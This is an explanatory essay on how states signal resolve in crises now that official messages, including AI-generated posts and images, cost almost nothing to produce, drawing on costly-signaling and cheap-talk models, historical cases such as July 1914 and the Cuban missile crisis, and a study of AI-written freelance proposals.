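# Crisis signaling between states when official messages cost almost nothing to produce

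## What a crisis signal is and which of its costs have fallen

Crisis signaling is how states in a dispute try to show one another what they would fight over, in the hope of avoiding war. Signals range from a private conversation between an ambassador and a foreign minister to a fleet moving toward a disputed coast. Much of the modern thinking on the subject dates from the Cold War, when the United States had to convince the Soviet Union that it would go to war for places far from home. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. The United States could always say that they would, but, as Schelling wrote, "saying so does not always make it believed."

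A head of state can now publish a threat from a phone, and generative AI can produce the wording, a picture or a video in moments. Several governments now do this in bulk. Whether it matters for war and peace depends on what made official statements believable in the first place.

### Why states doubt each other's warnings

In a hypothetical crisis, Belmar holds a fishing bank that its neighbor Arden also claims, and Arden is thinking of seizing it. Belmar's leaders know how much the bank matters to them, but Arden's leaders can only guess at Belmar's *resolve*, which is its willingness to fight rather than give way on this issue.

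Suppose a war would cost Belmar 20 and each side would win half the time. A resolved Belmar values the bank at 100, so it expects 30 from fighting (half of 100, less 20) and nothing from yielding, and it fights. An unresolved Belmar values the bank at only 30, expects to lose 5 by fighting, and yields. Arden gains 40 if it takes the bank unopposed and loses 40 if Belmar fights, so it moves whenever it thinks Belmar is more likely than not to yield. If Arden puts that chance at 70 percent, it moves, with a 30 percent risk of a war that would leave both sides worse off than splitting the bank evenly.

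Belmar can tell Arden that it will fight. This warning would be a *signal*, a statement or action meant to change what another state believes about the sender's resolve or intentions. But an unresolved Belmar has every reason to issue the same warning, because if Arden believed it, Belmar would keep a bank worth 30 just by issuing a press release. An unresolved Belmar's warning would be a *bluff*, a threat by a state that would back down if tested. Since Arden would hear the same words whether or not Belmar was resolved, it learns nothing from them. Its estimate stays at 70 percent, and it still moves.

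James Fearon proved a general version of this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his model, one state chooses how much to take from another. The other state, which alone knows its own costs of fighting, can first announce anything it likes about its vital interests. If the announcement changes neither side's payoffs, the first state takes the same amount whatever was announced, and the risk of war is also the same (setting aside cases where the first state chooses at random how much to take). Ignorance of the other side's resolve therefore only partly explains war. States could in principle ask each other, but they can't trust the answer because the state giving it gains by exaggerating.

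Fearon's main example is July 1914. On July 21 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect in Berlin, where officials had already discounted it. Three days earlier the German state secretary, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg also concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria and avoided asking the British pointed questions. Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29, by which time backing down had become much harder.

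Russia's foreign minister delivered the warning face to face, through the most formal channel available, but it still was not credible. This case is a reason to be cautious about blaming social media for the low credibility of official threats.

Theorists call a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked *cheap talk*. Cheap talk can carry information in some circumstances. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argued that such statements can change how states perceive each other's intentions, using a model in which states have more options than standing firm or backing down. But in a crisis like Arden and Belmar's, where one side wants to look as tough as possible, the starting assumption has to be that cheap talk carries very little information.

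### What makes a signal costly

Belmar needs to do something that an unresolved Belmar would not do. Suppose it stations a naval squadron on the bank, at a cost of 50. An unresolved Belmar would not spend 50 to protect something worth 30. A resolved one would, because keeping the bank at that price leaves it with 50, more than the 30 it expects from a war. Arden sees the ships, correctly concludes that Belmar is resolved and stays home. The squadron is a *costly signal*: one that an unresolved state would find too expensive or too risky to send. Sechser makes a similar point about threats in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. If issuing a threat cost nothing, anyone would issue one, and a threat would convey nothing about whoever made it.

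The idea predates the terminology. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, a 2000 profile, that by 1970 Jervis, a political scientist, had distinguished signals that a state can send "on the cheap" from what he called indices, meaning behavior that is too costly to fake or too much a part of what the state is to be faked.

Fearon lists five common ways to make a signal costly. A state can build weapons, mobilize troops, sign alliance treaties, support troops in a foreign land, or arrange matters so that its leaders suffer at home if the announcement proves false. Belmar's squadron, like mobilized troops, is a *sunk cost*, which Belmar bears at once whatever happens next. Political punishment at home works differently and matters most for posts. Suppose Belmar's president swears on television to fight for the bank, and voters would punish a retreat so badly that it would be worth minus 40. If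 Arden then lands, even a president who never cared much about the bank would lose 40 by retreating and only 5 by fighting, and so fights. Theorists call this *tying hands*, and they call the voters' punishment an *audience cost*. Schelling had the general idea in *The Art of Commitment*, where he wrote that a government wants to be in a position where some "overwhelming cost of not reacting" as it declared would oblige it to act.

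Tying its hands can also draw a state into war. If Arden mistakes the president's oath for bluster and lands anyway, the two countries end up fighting over something Belmar would have let go a week earlier. This is unintended *escalation*, a step up in the violence or stakes of a crisis. Fearon argues that costly signals do not in general remove the risk of war by miscalculation and may even increase it, because the actions that best prove resolve are often dangerous.

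CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That fits the television oath well but the squadron poorly, since Belmar pays for the squadron whether or not it backs down, although CSET also lists sunk costs among its mechanisms. The better test is whether a state that lacked resolve would have sent the signal too.

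### The cost of making a message and the cost of backing down

When people say that official messages have become "cheap," the word can refer to two different costs. One is the cost of making a message, which is the money, time and staff effort needed to produce and send it. The other is the cost of backing down, which is what the sender loses by making a threat and then failing to carry it out.

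The cost of producing a message and the cost of backing down from it can change separately. Belmar's president might spend a week with speechwriters on the oath or type it in a minute, but if voters would punish a retreat just as hard, retreating still costs the president 40. Belmar's foreign ministry could work for a month on a confidential note and lose nothing by abandoning it. Social media and generative AI have cut the cost of producing a message to almost nothing, but they do not by themselves change how voters, allies or rivals treat a leader who retreats.

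On the strict theory, the fall in the staff time needed to write official messages should hardly matter. That time never made a diplomatic note a costly signal, because the hours of drafting would not have deterred a government with a province at stake from bluffing.

Easier production can still affect signaling in two ways. First, governments sent fewer messages when each one took effort. Free production makes room for *noise*, messages that tell the receiver little about resolve and make the informative ones harder to pick out. Second, the cost of backing down may change. If a president swears an oath every day, people might stop keeping track of the broken ones, which would lower that cost. But the cost could also rise. *Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas 2020) introduces a volume on social media and nuclear crises in which Kelly Greenhill argues that escalatory rhetoric,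 once public, can tie leaders' hands. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from theory alone which will prevail.

A public threat can also affect how the government that makes it will act. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Schelling doubted that this fitted Kennedy's military doctrine. But he thought it inconceivable that Kennedy had told senior officials to ignore the statement, and even if it was only rhetoric, they would probably have read it as policy. Stating the threat therefore made the United States somewhat more likely to carry it out.

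A third cost, that of using force, tends to come up in this discussion but does not belong in it. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in her 2016 book *Cheap Threats* that drones, contractors and a volunteer army had made war so inexpensive for the United States that its threats no longer showed resolve. By her count, American threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterward. Sechser, reviewing the book, pointed out that the comparison rested on 19 cases and that reclassifying three doubtful ones lowered the Cold War figure to 27 percent. He also asked why anyone would doubt that a state will use force if doing so costs it little. That objection has no bearing on messages that cost little to produce.

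### From the diplomatic note to the post

Governments traditionally send official messages as diplomatic notes, which the State Department's *DipNotes User Manual* defines as official correspondence between the US government and a foreign one. Producing one takes many people. Under the department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023), one office drafts the document and identifies the other offices with a substantial interest in it, each of which can concur or dissent. If the drafters cannot reconcile a dissent, they must send it with the draft to an official senior to both sides. The department's Secretariat Staff then reviews every outgoing note.

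The State Department's *Correspondence Handbook* prescribes a first-person note for the most important correspondence, and in Washington only officials from the Secretary down to deputy assistant secretaries may sign one. The department also specified the paper, white with an embossed seal. Other agencies go through the State Department too. The Social Security Administration (2024), for example, tells its staff to route replies to diplomatic notes that way.

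The department warns its staff that excessive clearances can do as much harm as no coordination. In an emergency, a bureau may skip clearances if it takes responsibility and promptly tells the offices it left out. American missions now draft and send the notes through an application, which saves typing and carrying, but the procedure still requires someone in each interested office to write "ok" next to their name.

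I would not call the old system good at its job in a crisis.

In 1962, the American side took more than 12 hours to process one of Khrushchev's messages, according to Maranzani (2013), in *In Case of Emergency*. The CIA's *Message from Moscow* recounts that the Soviet government was mindful of how slow diplomatic channels were when it agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba. The two governments set up the Washington–Moscow hotline afterward. But speed was only part of the trouble. The State Department's official history, *Cuban Missile Crisis*, records that Kennedy and Khrushchev struggled to read each other's intentions despite a flurry of messages, or perhaps because of it. That is a historian's aside rather than a finding, but it is an early example of the worry that too many messages can make intentions harder to read.

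US President Donald Trump routinely makes official announcements on Truth Social, his own social network, and his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, has said that his posts represent official US policy (McCudden, 2026, *What 3,725 (and counting) of Trump's anti-press posts look like*). The State Department's clearance rules apply only to the State Department, so they don't require anyone to approve a president's post before he publishes it.

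The volume of posts has grown along with the freedom to post. *Donald Trump*, a German news report (Kais, 2026), cites a Daily Beast count of 861 posts by Trump in May 2026, more than 27 a day, against 238 tweets in May 2018, during his first term. His quietest month of the second term, September 2025, had 430. Trump is an extreme case, and the count covers everything he posted, so it shows how much other material now surrounds his crisis signals but not how many he sent. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, McCudden's organization, has logged more than 3,720 attacks on the press in his posts since 2015, nearly one a day, and a foreign ministry looking for threats has to read past all of them.

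Generated media add to the volume of messages. Trump posted more than 40 AI-made images over several hours on one Sunday in July 2026, the year of the war with Iran, according to Raw Story's *Trump alarms critics after hour-long posting spree* (2026). One showed him standing on an Iranian oil tanker with the words "It is our oil tanker now!" Others showed late-night comedians begging. An analyst in Tehran could reasonably have read the tanker image as a joke or as a statement of intent by the commander of the navy that might seize the ship.

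Jablanski and colleagues observed in 2020 that officials monitor the posts of rival leaders and their subordinates to work out, at least partly, what those leaders intend. They also imagined the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis with social media. Kennedy might not have had days to deliberate in private, or been able to choose which of Khrushchev's letters to answer. This thought experiment predates generative AI making pictures and prose nearly free to produce, but it identifies time as something the clearance system provided almost by accident.

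### What counts as official

Official messages are those a government issues under its own name or through people and bodies that openly speak for it. They include messages from the accounts of leaders, ministries, embassies and armed forces. They also include state media, though a commentary on state television commits a government to much less than a statement by its president.

Anonymous or merely sympathetic accounts do not qualify as official, even if they closely follow the government's line. Neither do covert operations such as Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose paid staff spread false stories before the 2016 US election, according to Jablanski and colleagues. Such accounts can do plenty of damage in a crisis, but a state cannot stake its reputation on a message it denies having sent, so it has nothing to back down from. If a president reposts an anonymous supporter's picture,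 however, the repost is official.

*Authentication* is deciding whether a message really comes from its stated sender, which is a separate problem from deciding whether the sender means it. In July 1914, for example, the Germans knew who was warning them but still had to judge whether the sender meant it.

Two questions remain to be tested. Do official messages that are easy to produce make the serious ones harder to recognize? If so, does that raise the risk of war? The answer to the first could be yes and the answer to the second no. Governments that can no longer tell which of a rival's messages are serious might ignore them all and watch its ships, and be no worse informed than Berlin was. Or the rival, finding its messages ignored, might have to move its ships to be taken seriously, which could make war more likely.

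## Costly signals: what models of sunk costs and audience costs predict

Belmar could try to convince Arden with a squadron or with its president's public oath. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) models each kind of signal as a game and compares them.

### How a squadron and an oath sort states

Both games have the same sequence of moves. Belmar learns how much the bank matters to it and picks a signal of any size, including none. Arden sees the signal and decides whether to land. If Arden lands, Belmar fights or gives way. The games differ only in when Belmar bears the cost of its signal. It bears the cost of the squadron in every case, but that of the oath only if Arden lands and Belmar then gives way.

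As before, the bank is worth 100 to a resolved Belmar and 30 to an unresolved one, a war costs Belmar 20 with even odds of winning, and Arden puts the chance that Belmar is unresolved at 70 percent. This time Arden has a secret too, which is whether its government wants the bank badly enough to land even if it is certain of a war. The chance that it does is one in five, so a signal that Arden believes completely will still keep it away only four times in five.

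An unresolved Belmar that sent the squadron as a bluff would keep the bank four times in five, which is worth 24 to it, so the squadron must cost at least 24 to deter bluffing. A resolved Belmar will pay that much. Without a signal, Arden would land and Belmar would expect 30 from the resulting war, but a signal that Arden believes raises Belmar's expected payoff to 86 before the cost of the ships. War then breaks out only when a resolved Belmar meets an Arden that nothing would deter, which happens 6 percent of the time.

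Unlike the squadron, the oath makes even an unresolved Belmar prefer fighting to retreating once the president has sworn it. Arden knows this, so it believes the oath from either kind of Belmar. Both kinds swear it, and neither ever incurs the audience cost. On average, Belmar can expect about 42 from the oath and about 19 from the squadron. But an Arden that nothing would deter now always ends up at war, even with a Belmar that would otherwise have let the bank go, so the risk of war is 20 percent.

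Fearon found that this trade-off holds generally. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though the ability to tie their hands creates a greater risk of war. In his games, leaders also never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never create a cost and then fail to respond to a challenge. He called this a puzzle because real governments sometimes bluff.

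An earlier model, from Fearon's (1994) *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, explains why so much of this literature is about democracies. It treats a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on, so the other side can learn from a leader's decision to stay in. Once such a crisis has begun, publicly known military strength and interests have no direct effect on who gives way. The outcome depends instead on which leader would face the higher audience cost for retreating. Fearon expected that leader to be the democratic one, and concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than autocracies can.

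### Separating, pooling and the outcomes in between

Game theorists sort the results of such games by how much the receiver learns. In a *separating* outcome, resolved and unresolved states act differently, so the signal settles the question. The squadron separates: Arden sees ships only if Belmar is resolved. In a *pooling* outcome, both kinds of state do the same thing and the receiver learns nothing about which kind it faces. Press releases that cost nothing pool, because everyone issues them. (The oath pools too, but there it doesn't matter, since either Belmar would now fight.)

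In a *partly separating* outcome, every resolved state sends the signal, and so do some unresolved ones. A threat then raises the rival's estimate of the sender's resolve but leaves the rival uncertain. This is probably the closest of the three outcomes to ordinary diplomacy, where a threat has some effect but a rival still wonders whether to test it.

### What a bluff pays

The leaders in Fearon's games can make a signal as costly as they need it to be, but a real president can't choose how angry voters will get. Suppose, then, that the public sets the cost of backing down and that the bank is always worth 100 to Belmar. Arden doesn't know whether Belmar could survive a war. If it couldn't, fighting would leave Belmar 250 worse off on balance, so it would rather retreat under any of the audience costs considered here, though it could still threaten to fight.

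Say Arden believes the threat and stays home with probability 0.6. The message costs *c* to make, and backing down costs *a*. The bluff wins 100 six times in ten and loses *a* the other four, so it pays

60 − 0.4*a* − *c*.

If Belmar stays silent, Arden takes the bank and Belmar's payoff is 0. If the audience cost *a* is 50 and the message cost *c* is 5, bluffing gives Belmar 35, so it bluffs. If social media and AI cut *c* to 0, bluffing gives 40 and Belmar still bluffs. If *a* is 200, bluffing gives −25 when *c* is 5 and −20 when *c* is 0, so Belmar stays silent in both cases.

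Making messages free changes the decision to bluff only near the break-even point, when *a* is between 137.5 and 150. At *a* = 145, for example, a bluff loses 3 if the message costs 5 and gains 2 if it costs nothing. Outside that range, a government does the same thing whether its threat took a week to draft or ten seconds on a phone. A cost of 5 is a generous allowance for drafting, and a smaller one would narrow the range.

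### What happens when the rival adjusts

The 0.6 can't stay constant, though. Suppose *a* is 50, so that every unresolved Belmar bluffs. Arden then learns nothing from a threat, because resolved and unresolved governments both make them. It returns to its starting estimate that Belmar will probably yield, and it lands. Bluffing now leaves Belmar worse off, so Belmar stops bluffing. But then only sincere threats remain, so Arden has reason to believe them all, and bluffing becomes worthwhile again.

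This becomes stable when neither side can gain by changing its behavior. The original Arden gains 40 from an unopposed landing and loses 40 in a war, so after a threat it does equally well on average by landing or staying out when exactly half of the threats it hears are bluffs. Belmar is resolved in 30 of every 100 crises and always threatens in those, so it must bluff in 30 of the other 70 and stay silent in 40.

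Belmar has to be indifferent between bluffing and silence, which happens when Arden believes threats with probability (*a* + *c*) / (100 + *a*). If *a* is 50 and messages are free, that probability is one in three. War breaks out when Arden tests a sincere threat, so the probability of war is 30 percent times the chance that Arden doesn't believe the threat.

| Cost of backing down (*a*) | Bluff pays, at belief 0.6, if the message costs 5 | If it is free | Risk of war after Arden adjusts, if the message costs 5 | If it is free |
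|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 40 | 19% | 20% |
| 145 | −3 | 2 | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| 200 | −25 | −20 | 9.5% | 10% |

Making messages free raises the risk of war by at most one percentage point, while cutting the cost of backing down from 200 to 50 doubles the risk.

Perhaps more surprisingly, the share of bluffs is the same in every cell of the table. It depends on what Arden stands to win and lose, and has nothing to do with *a* or *c*. Cheaper bluffing shows up as more testing by Arden, so anyone who looked for the effect of social media by counting empty threats could miss it. (All this assumes that each crisis produces one threat and that Arden reads it. A hundred threats a month is a different problem.)

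### When audience costs are too small to stop bluffing

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) develop a more general version in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*. Their defender is resolved or unresolved, as Belmar is, and their challenger has a private value for the prize, so some challengers will attack whatever they believe about the defender's resolve. The model's important feature is a limit on the audience cost the defender can create.

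If the ceiling on audience costs is high, the defender does better by tying its hands than by sinking costs, as Fearon found. As the ceiling falls, the equilibrium moves from separating to partly separating and then to pooling. Once the ceiling is too low either to deter bluffing or to commit bluffers to fighting, war is always more likely than with sunk costs. An unresolved defender never fights in this range. The extra wars occur because challengers who would have left a defender alone had they known it was resolved attack in the hope that its threat is a bluff.

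In one of their illustrations, a resolved defender that signals by sinking costs ends up fighting one challenger in three. By their formulas, the same defender fights four in seven if it has to rely on audience costs capped below the value that even an unresolved defender puts on the prize, unless the challenger was already very confident of the defender's resolve.

When audience costs are so low that everyone bluffs, raising them slightly only hurts the defender. Its threats carry no more information than before, and an unresolved defender whose bluff fails suffers a bigger penalty. A government can therefore be better off with a public that punishes it less, so leaders may not always try to protect their own credibility.

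Experiments suggest that voters punish leaders who retreat. Sawada and colleagues judge the evidence that this punishment is usually large enough to bind leaders to be weaker, and historians have found few crises in which it clearly mattered. If the skeptics are right, audience costs normally have a low ceiling, and did so before social media.

### Why audience costs may be shrinking

An audience cost arises only if voters hear the threat, notice the retreat, and hold it against the leader. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, argue that the current media environment makes this sequence less reliable. They use *information disorder* to mean an environment in which almost anyone can make and circulate content, false or misleading material spreads quickly, and algorithms amplify sensational and fragmented stories at the expense of a shared set of facts.

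Morse and Pratt point out that to punish a leader, citizens have to come across information that may contradict what they already believe. People who get their news from social media are much more likely to see things that confirm their beliefs. Leaders can also supply an excuse. Morse and Pratt's earlier research found that governments can soften the backlash for breaking international rules by inventing a persuasive pretext. A president who needs a retreat to look like a victory could presumably do the same, using a doctored video if necessary.

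Morse and Pratt expect the damage to fall mainly on democracies, since Russia and China already filter what their people see and can use new tools to do so. Democracies with a mature and fairly open press have the most to lose. Where governments previously censored or controlled the media, a flood of new sources might help citizens hold leaders to account. Morse and Pratt therefore conclude that if democratic accountability erodes, so does the advantage that Fearon thought democracies had in sending credible signals during crises.

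In the bluffing example, this argument implies that *a* is falling. If *a* fell from 200 to 50 for democratic leaders, the risk of war in the example would double, regardless of what their posts cost to produce.

But the argument about crises takes up one short paragraph, with no model or data behind it. Morse and Pratt say that there is comparatively little evidence on how these changes affect bargaining between states, and they acknowledge that researchers dispute how much misinformation changes people's opinions. Several of the studies they cite found little or no effect from fake news or from reshared posts. A broken promise to go to war is also much harder to miss than, say, a false claim about tariff revenue. The last step in the argument is probably the weakest, because voters may notice the retreat and still let their own side's leader get away with it. Other research suggests that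 autocrats face audience costs too, so the democratic advantage may have been smaller than Fearon supposed even before these changes.

### Costs that are neither sunk nor tied to a retreat

If audience costs are unreliable, a government might look for another way to make its signals credible. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two types of cost differ in both timing and conditionality. A state incurs a sunk cost immediately, whatever happens later, but incurs an audience cost only if it later backs down. Separating timing from conditionality gives four combinations, two of which are new kinds of cost.

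*Installment costs* fall due later, whatever happens. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the years of guarding and maintaining it are installments. *Reducible costs* fall due now, but the state gets some of the value back if it carries out its threat. A government that evacuates civilians from a disputed border has wasted its money if peace holds, but if war comes, it has already done something it would have needed to do anyway. The evacuation lowers the remaining cost of fighting, which makes the threat to fight more believable.

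Quek thinks reducible costs explain why apparently minor gestures sometimes impress rivals. When Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also said he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. A few days later, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received that report just before he decided to write his October 26 letter proposing a settlement. Two other alarming reports arrived with it, so nobody can say how much the one about the hospitals influenced him.

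In December 2017 Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a piece of territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one mechanism and to a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly." In one reducible-cost condition, respondents read that X had paid 10 and would get 10 back if it fulfilled its threat. All respondents then rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 to 6.

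| Kind of cost | Average credibility at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

At a low cost of 2, only reducible costs made a threat more credible. The other three kinds made threats slightly less credible than free signals did, but none of those differences was statistically significant. A cost of 10 clearly made threats more credible for every kind except installment costs, where the gain over a free signal could easily have been due to chance.

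The reducible-cost result looks a little less impressive next to the other rows. This signal had the lowest credibility when it was free, at 3.11, and a reducible cost of 2 raised it only to 4.04, below the rating people gave a tied-hands threat with a penalty of zero. The wording evidently mattered even when no money was at stake. Telling people that X gets its 10 back if it attacks also comes close to telling them that X has a reason to attack.

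The sunk-cost row is the useful one for official messages, because the labor that goes into a diplomatic note is a small sunk cost. Quek's respondents found a threat with a small sunk cost no more believable than one with none, which suggests that governments lose little credibility when that labor disappears. The respondents were ordinary Americans judging imaginary countries, and they were told the cost, whereas a foreign ministry has to guess it. But officials may not judge signals very differently from ordinary people. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that members of Israel's parliament, like the Israeli public, read both sunk costs and tied hands as signs of resolve.

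*Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the examples that scholars of international relations use and found almost no clear-cut cases of states spending money just to show resolve. Mobilizing troops costs money, but it also makes victory likelier and commits a government in public, so a rival who takes the mobilization seriously could be reacting to any of these. Noam Reich, a political scientist at Yale, proposes a competing theory in which resolved states don't bother with sunk costs or audience costs, and other states take an investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. If he is right, a government that repeatedly announces its determination may look less determined.

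### Making a small cost informative

The main proposal of Sawada and colleagues is one way for a nearly free signal to separate resolved states from bluffers. The squadron had to cost 24 because an unresolved Belmar could also choose to send it. Suppose instead that Belmar passes a law before it knows how much it will care about the bank. The law requires the navy to fire a flare over the bank if the government finds it would fight, and to do nothing otherwise. If the law really binds, an unresolved Belmar can't fire the flare. Arden can then believe the flare even though it costs only a few dollars, because the cost no longer has to deter bluffers. The signal only has to be visible and different from doing nothing.

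The defender always does better under such a rule than with ordinary sunk costs, and the chance of war is the same. It also does better than with audience costs too small to stop bluffing, and war is less likely.

The rule can even reverse the usual meaning of a signal. If Belmar is more likely than not to be resolved, the arrangement that costs least on average is for Belmar to fire the flare only when it is unresolved, because that case is rarer. Silence then means that Belmar will fight. It is hard to picture a parliament passing a law that obliges the navy to advertise its own weakness, as this arrangement would require.

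The result depends on whether the government can bind itself. An unresolved Belmar would want to break the rule once the crisis comes. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated systems, and they cite DEFCON, the American scale of military readiness, as a partial precedent. During the Cuban crisis, Defense Secretary McNamara warned that the Soviets would know immediately if the United States lowered its alert, and would take that as a sign. He also noted that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. But a president can order a higher DEFCON level as a bluff. Sawada and colleagues leave the case of a government that can alter its plan or override its algorithm for later work.

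A deeper problem is that resolve is private. A law can tie an action to something officials can record, such as enemy troops at a border. It is much harder to tie an action to how much a president cares about a fishing bank, and a president who wanted to bluff could claim to care a great deal.

The prospects look even worse for official statements. Sawada and colleagues find it difficult to imagine a country requiring its government to make certain public statements, and no others, under certain conditions. A president who posts 27 times a day is far from operating under such a rule.

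### Where the cost of making a message was the signal

So far the cost of making a message has hardly mattered. It mattered a great deal in the market for freelance programmers, where Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened when that cost collapsed.

They used internal data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, and they split it at the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. To measure the signal, they had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job post, giving double weight to evidence that the worker had read the post and tailored the answer. They measured effort as the time each worker took between opening the post and applying, which averaged about a minute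 and a half before ChatGPT.

Workers who spent longer on their proposals wrote more tailored ones, and the pattern held when Galdin and Silbert compared applications from the same worker. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a price cut of about $26, on jobs that typically paid around $113. This preference made sense, because workers who wrote more tailored proposals were also more likely to finish the job successfully.

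After ChatGPT's release, proposals improved but became less informative to employers. The average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18. By 2024, the same improvement in tailoring was worth only about $15 to an employer, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job successfully. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that workers spent more time on were less tailored.

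To isolate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The simulation removed the signal completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still paid something for a tailored proposal. The total loss was only about 1 percent of the value the market created, partly because wages fell, so employers paid less for the weaker workers they got.

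A threat resembles a cover letter in the way that matters most for theory. The sender knows something the receiver needs to know, and weak senders want to look strong and can use the same words as strong ones. Employers have lost faith in cover letters for this reason, so one might expect foreign ministries to lose faith in threats too.

However, the effort of writing a good proposal separated good programmers from bad ones because good programmers found it easier, whereas a resolved Belmar drafts its notes no faster than an unresolved one. The stakes also differ enormously. With 29 applicants for each job, an application was worth less than $4 on average, even before accounting for the work of doing the job, so spending a minute and a half on one mattered. The time it takes to draft a threat is trivial compared with the territory at stake.

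The other big difference between governments and job applicants is that a government whose bluff fails still has to back down in front of its voters and allies. An applicant who sends an insincere letter and doesn't get the job loses nothing afterward, so once the writing is free, insincerity has no cost.

The comparison probably fits routine diplomatic protests best, such as those over a detained trawler or an insulting speech. The stakes are low enough for staff time to be a meaningful signal, and nobody at home will punish a government for dropping the matter. A ministry that pushed a protest through half a dozen offices at least showed that somebody cared. If drafting takes almost no effort, that information could be lost, much as it was on Freelancer.com, although nobody seems to have measured this in diplomacy.

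Employers also had trouble keeping up with the applications. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, but the number employers looked at rose only from 12 to about 17, so the share they considered fell by 14 percentage points. More than 99.9 percent of the applications came from people who had never worked for that employer. A foreign ministry whose rival posts all day has a similar problem, but it has the advantage of knowing the sender.

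## Cheap talk: when free words inform and what volume does to them

Employers could learn something about programmers' ability from their Freelancer.com proposals because good programmers found proposals easier to write. A post that takes no effort to write lacks that clue, so what a reader can learn from it depends on what the writer gains by being believed.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with a job applicant. A company has one job that needs high ability and another that suits someone less able. If the applicant would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the company how able she is, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she would want it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from her claim.

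In the fishing dispute, Belmar is in the second position, since it wants Arden to stay away whether or not it is resolved.

Most relationships between states fall between these extremes. Suppose Belmar's ally Corran wants to send as many patrol boats as the danger to Belmar warrants, from 0 to 100. Every level of danger is equally likely, and only Belmar knows the true one. Belmar would like 10 more boats than Corran thinks right. If Belmar reported an exact figure, it would add 10 to the true number, Corran would learn to subtract 10, Belmar would then add 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

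Belmar can still inform Corran using only two words. Suppose "concerned" means a danger below 30 and "alarmed" means anything higher. Corran sends the average for each, which is 15 boats or 65. At a danger of exactly 30, Belmar wants 40 boats, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 boats at any lower danger and 65 at any higher one, so it tells the truth, because lying would get it a number further from what it wants.

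In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reveals only which band the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more informative the messages can be. If Belmar wanted only 5 extra boats, it could use three words, one for each band. If it wanted 25 or more, Corran could learn nothing from its messages.

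The number of useful words therefore depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge, not on how easy words are to produce. A ministry with a language model could express a thousand degrees of concern, but Corran could still use only two.

Cheap talk can also fail to inform even when it could. If Corran ignores everything Belmar says, Belmar has no reason to choose its words with care, and then Corran is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium, and one exists in every game of cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect babbling between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. People normally start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Good diplomats do roughly this, but doing it for every post takes time.

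### Messages of peace

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) studies messages meant to calm a rival in a crisis, using a model with strong assumptions. Two groups meet repeatedly. Each is permanently either normal or bad and knows only its own type. Bad groups always attack. A normal group does best if both sides hold back, but it would rather attack than be the only one to hold back, so it needs some confidence that the other side won't attack. Each person lives for two periods and remembers one thing from youth, a possibly mistaken impression of what the opponent did. Only the older person can send a message, and only the younger person on the other side sees it.

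In this model, free messages carry no information. Every sender, including one about to attack, benefits if the other side lowers its guard, so they would all send whichever message achieved that.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then attach a tiny cost to the peaceful message. The cost is lowest for a normal sender with a favorable memory of the other side, higher for a normal sender with an alarming memory, and at least as high again for a bad sender. They conclude that the message becomes somewhat informative again, because only normal senders with a favorable memory still send it, and the receiver sometimes holds back on hearing it.

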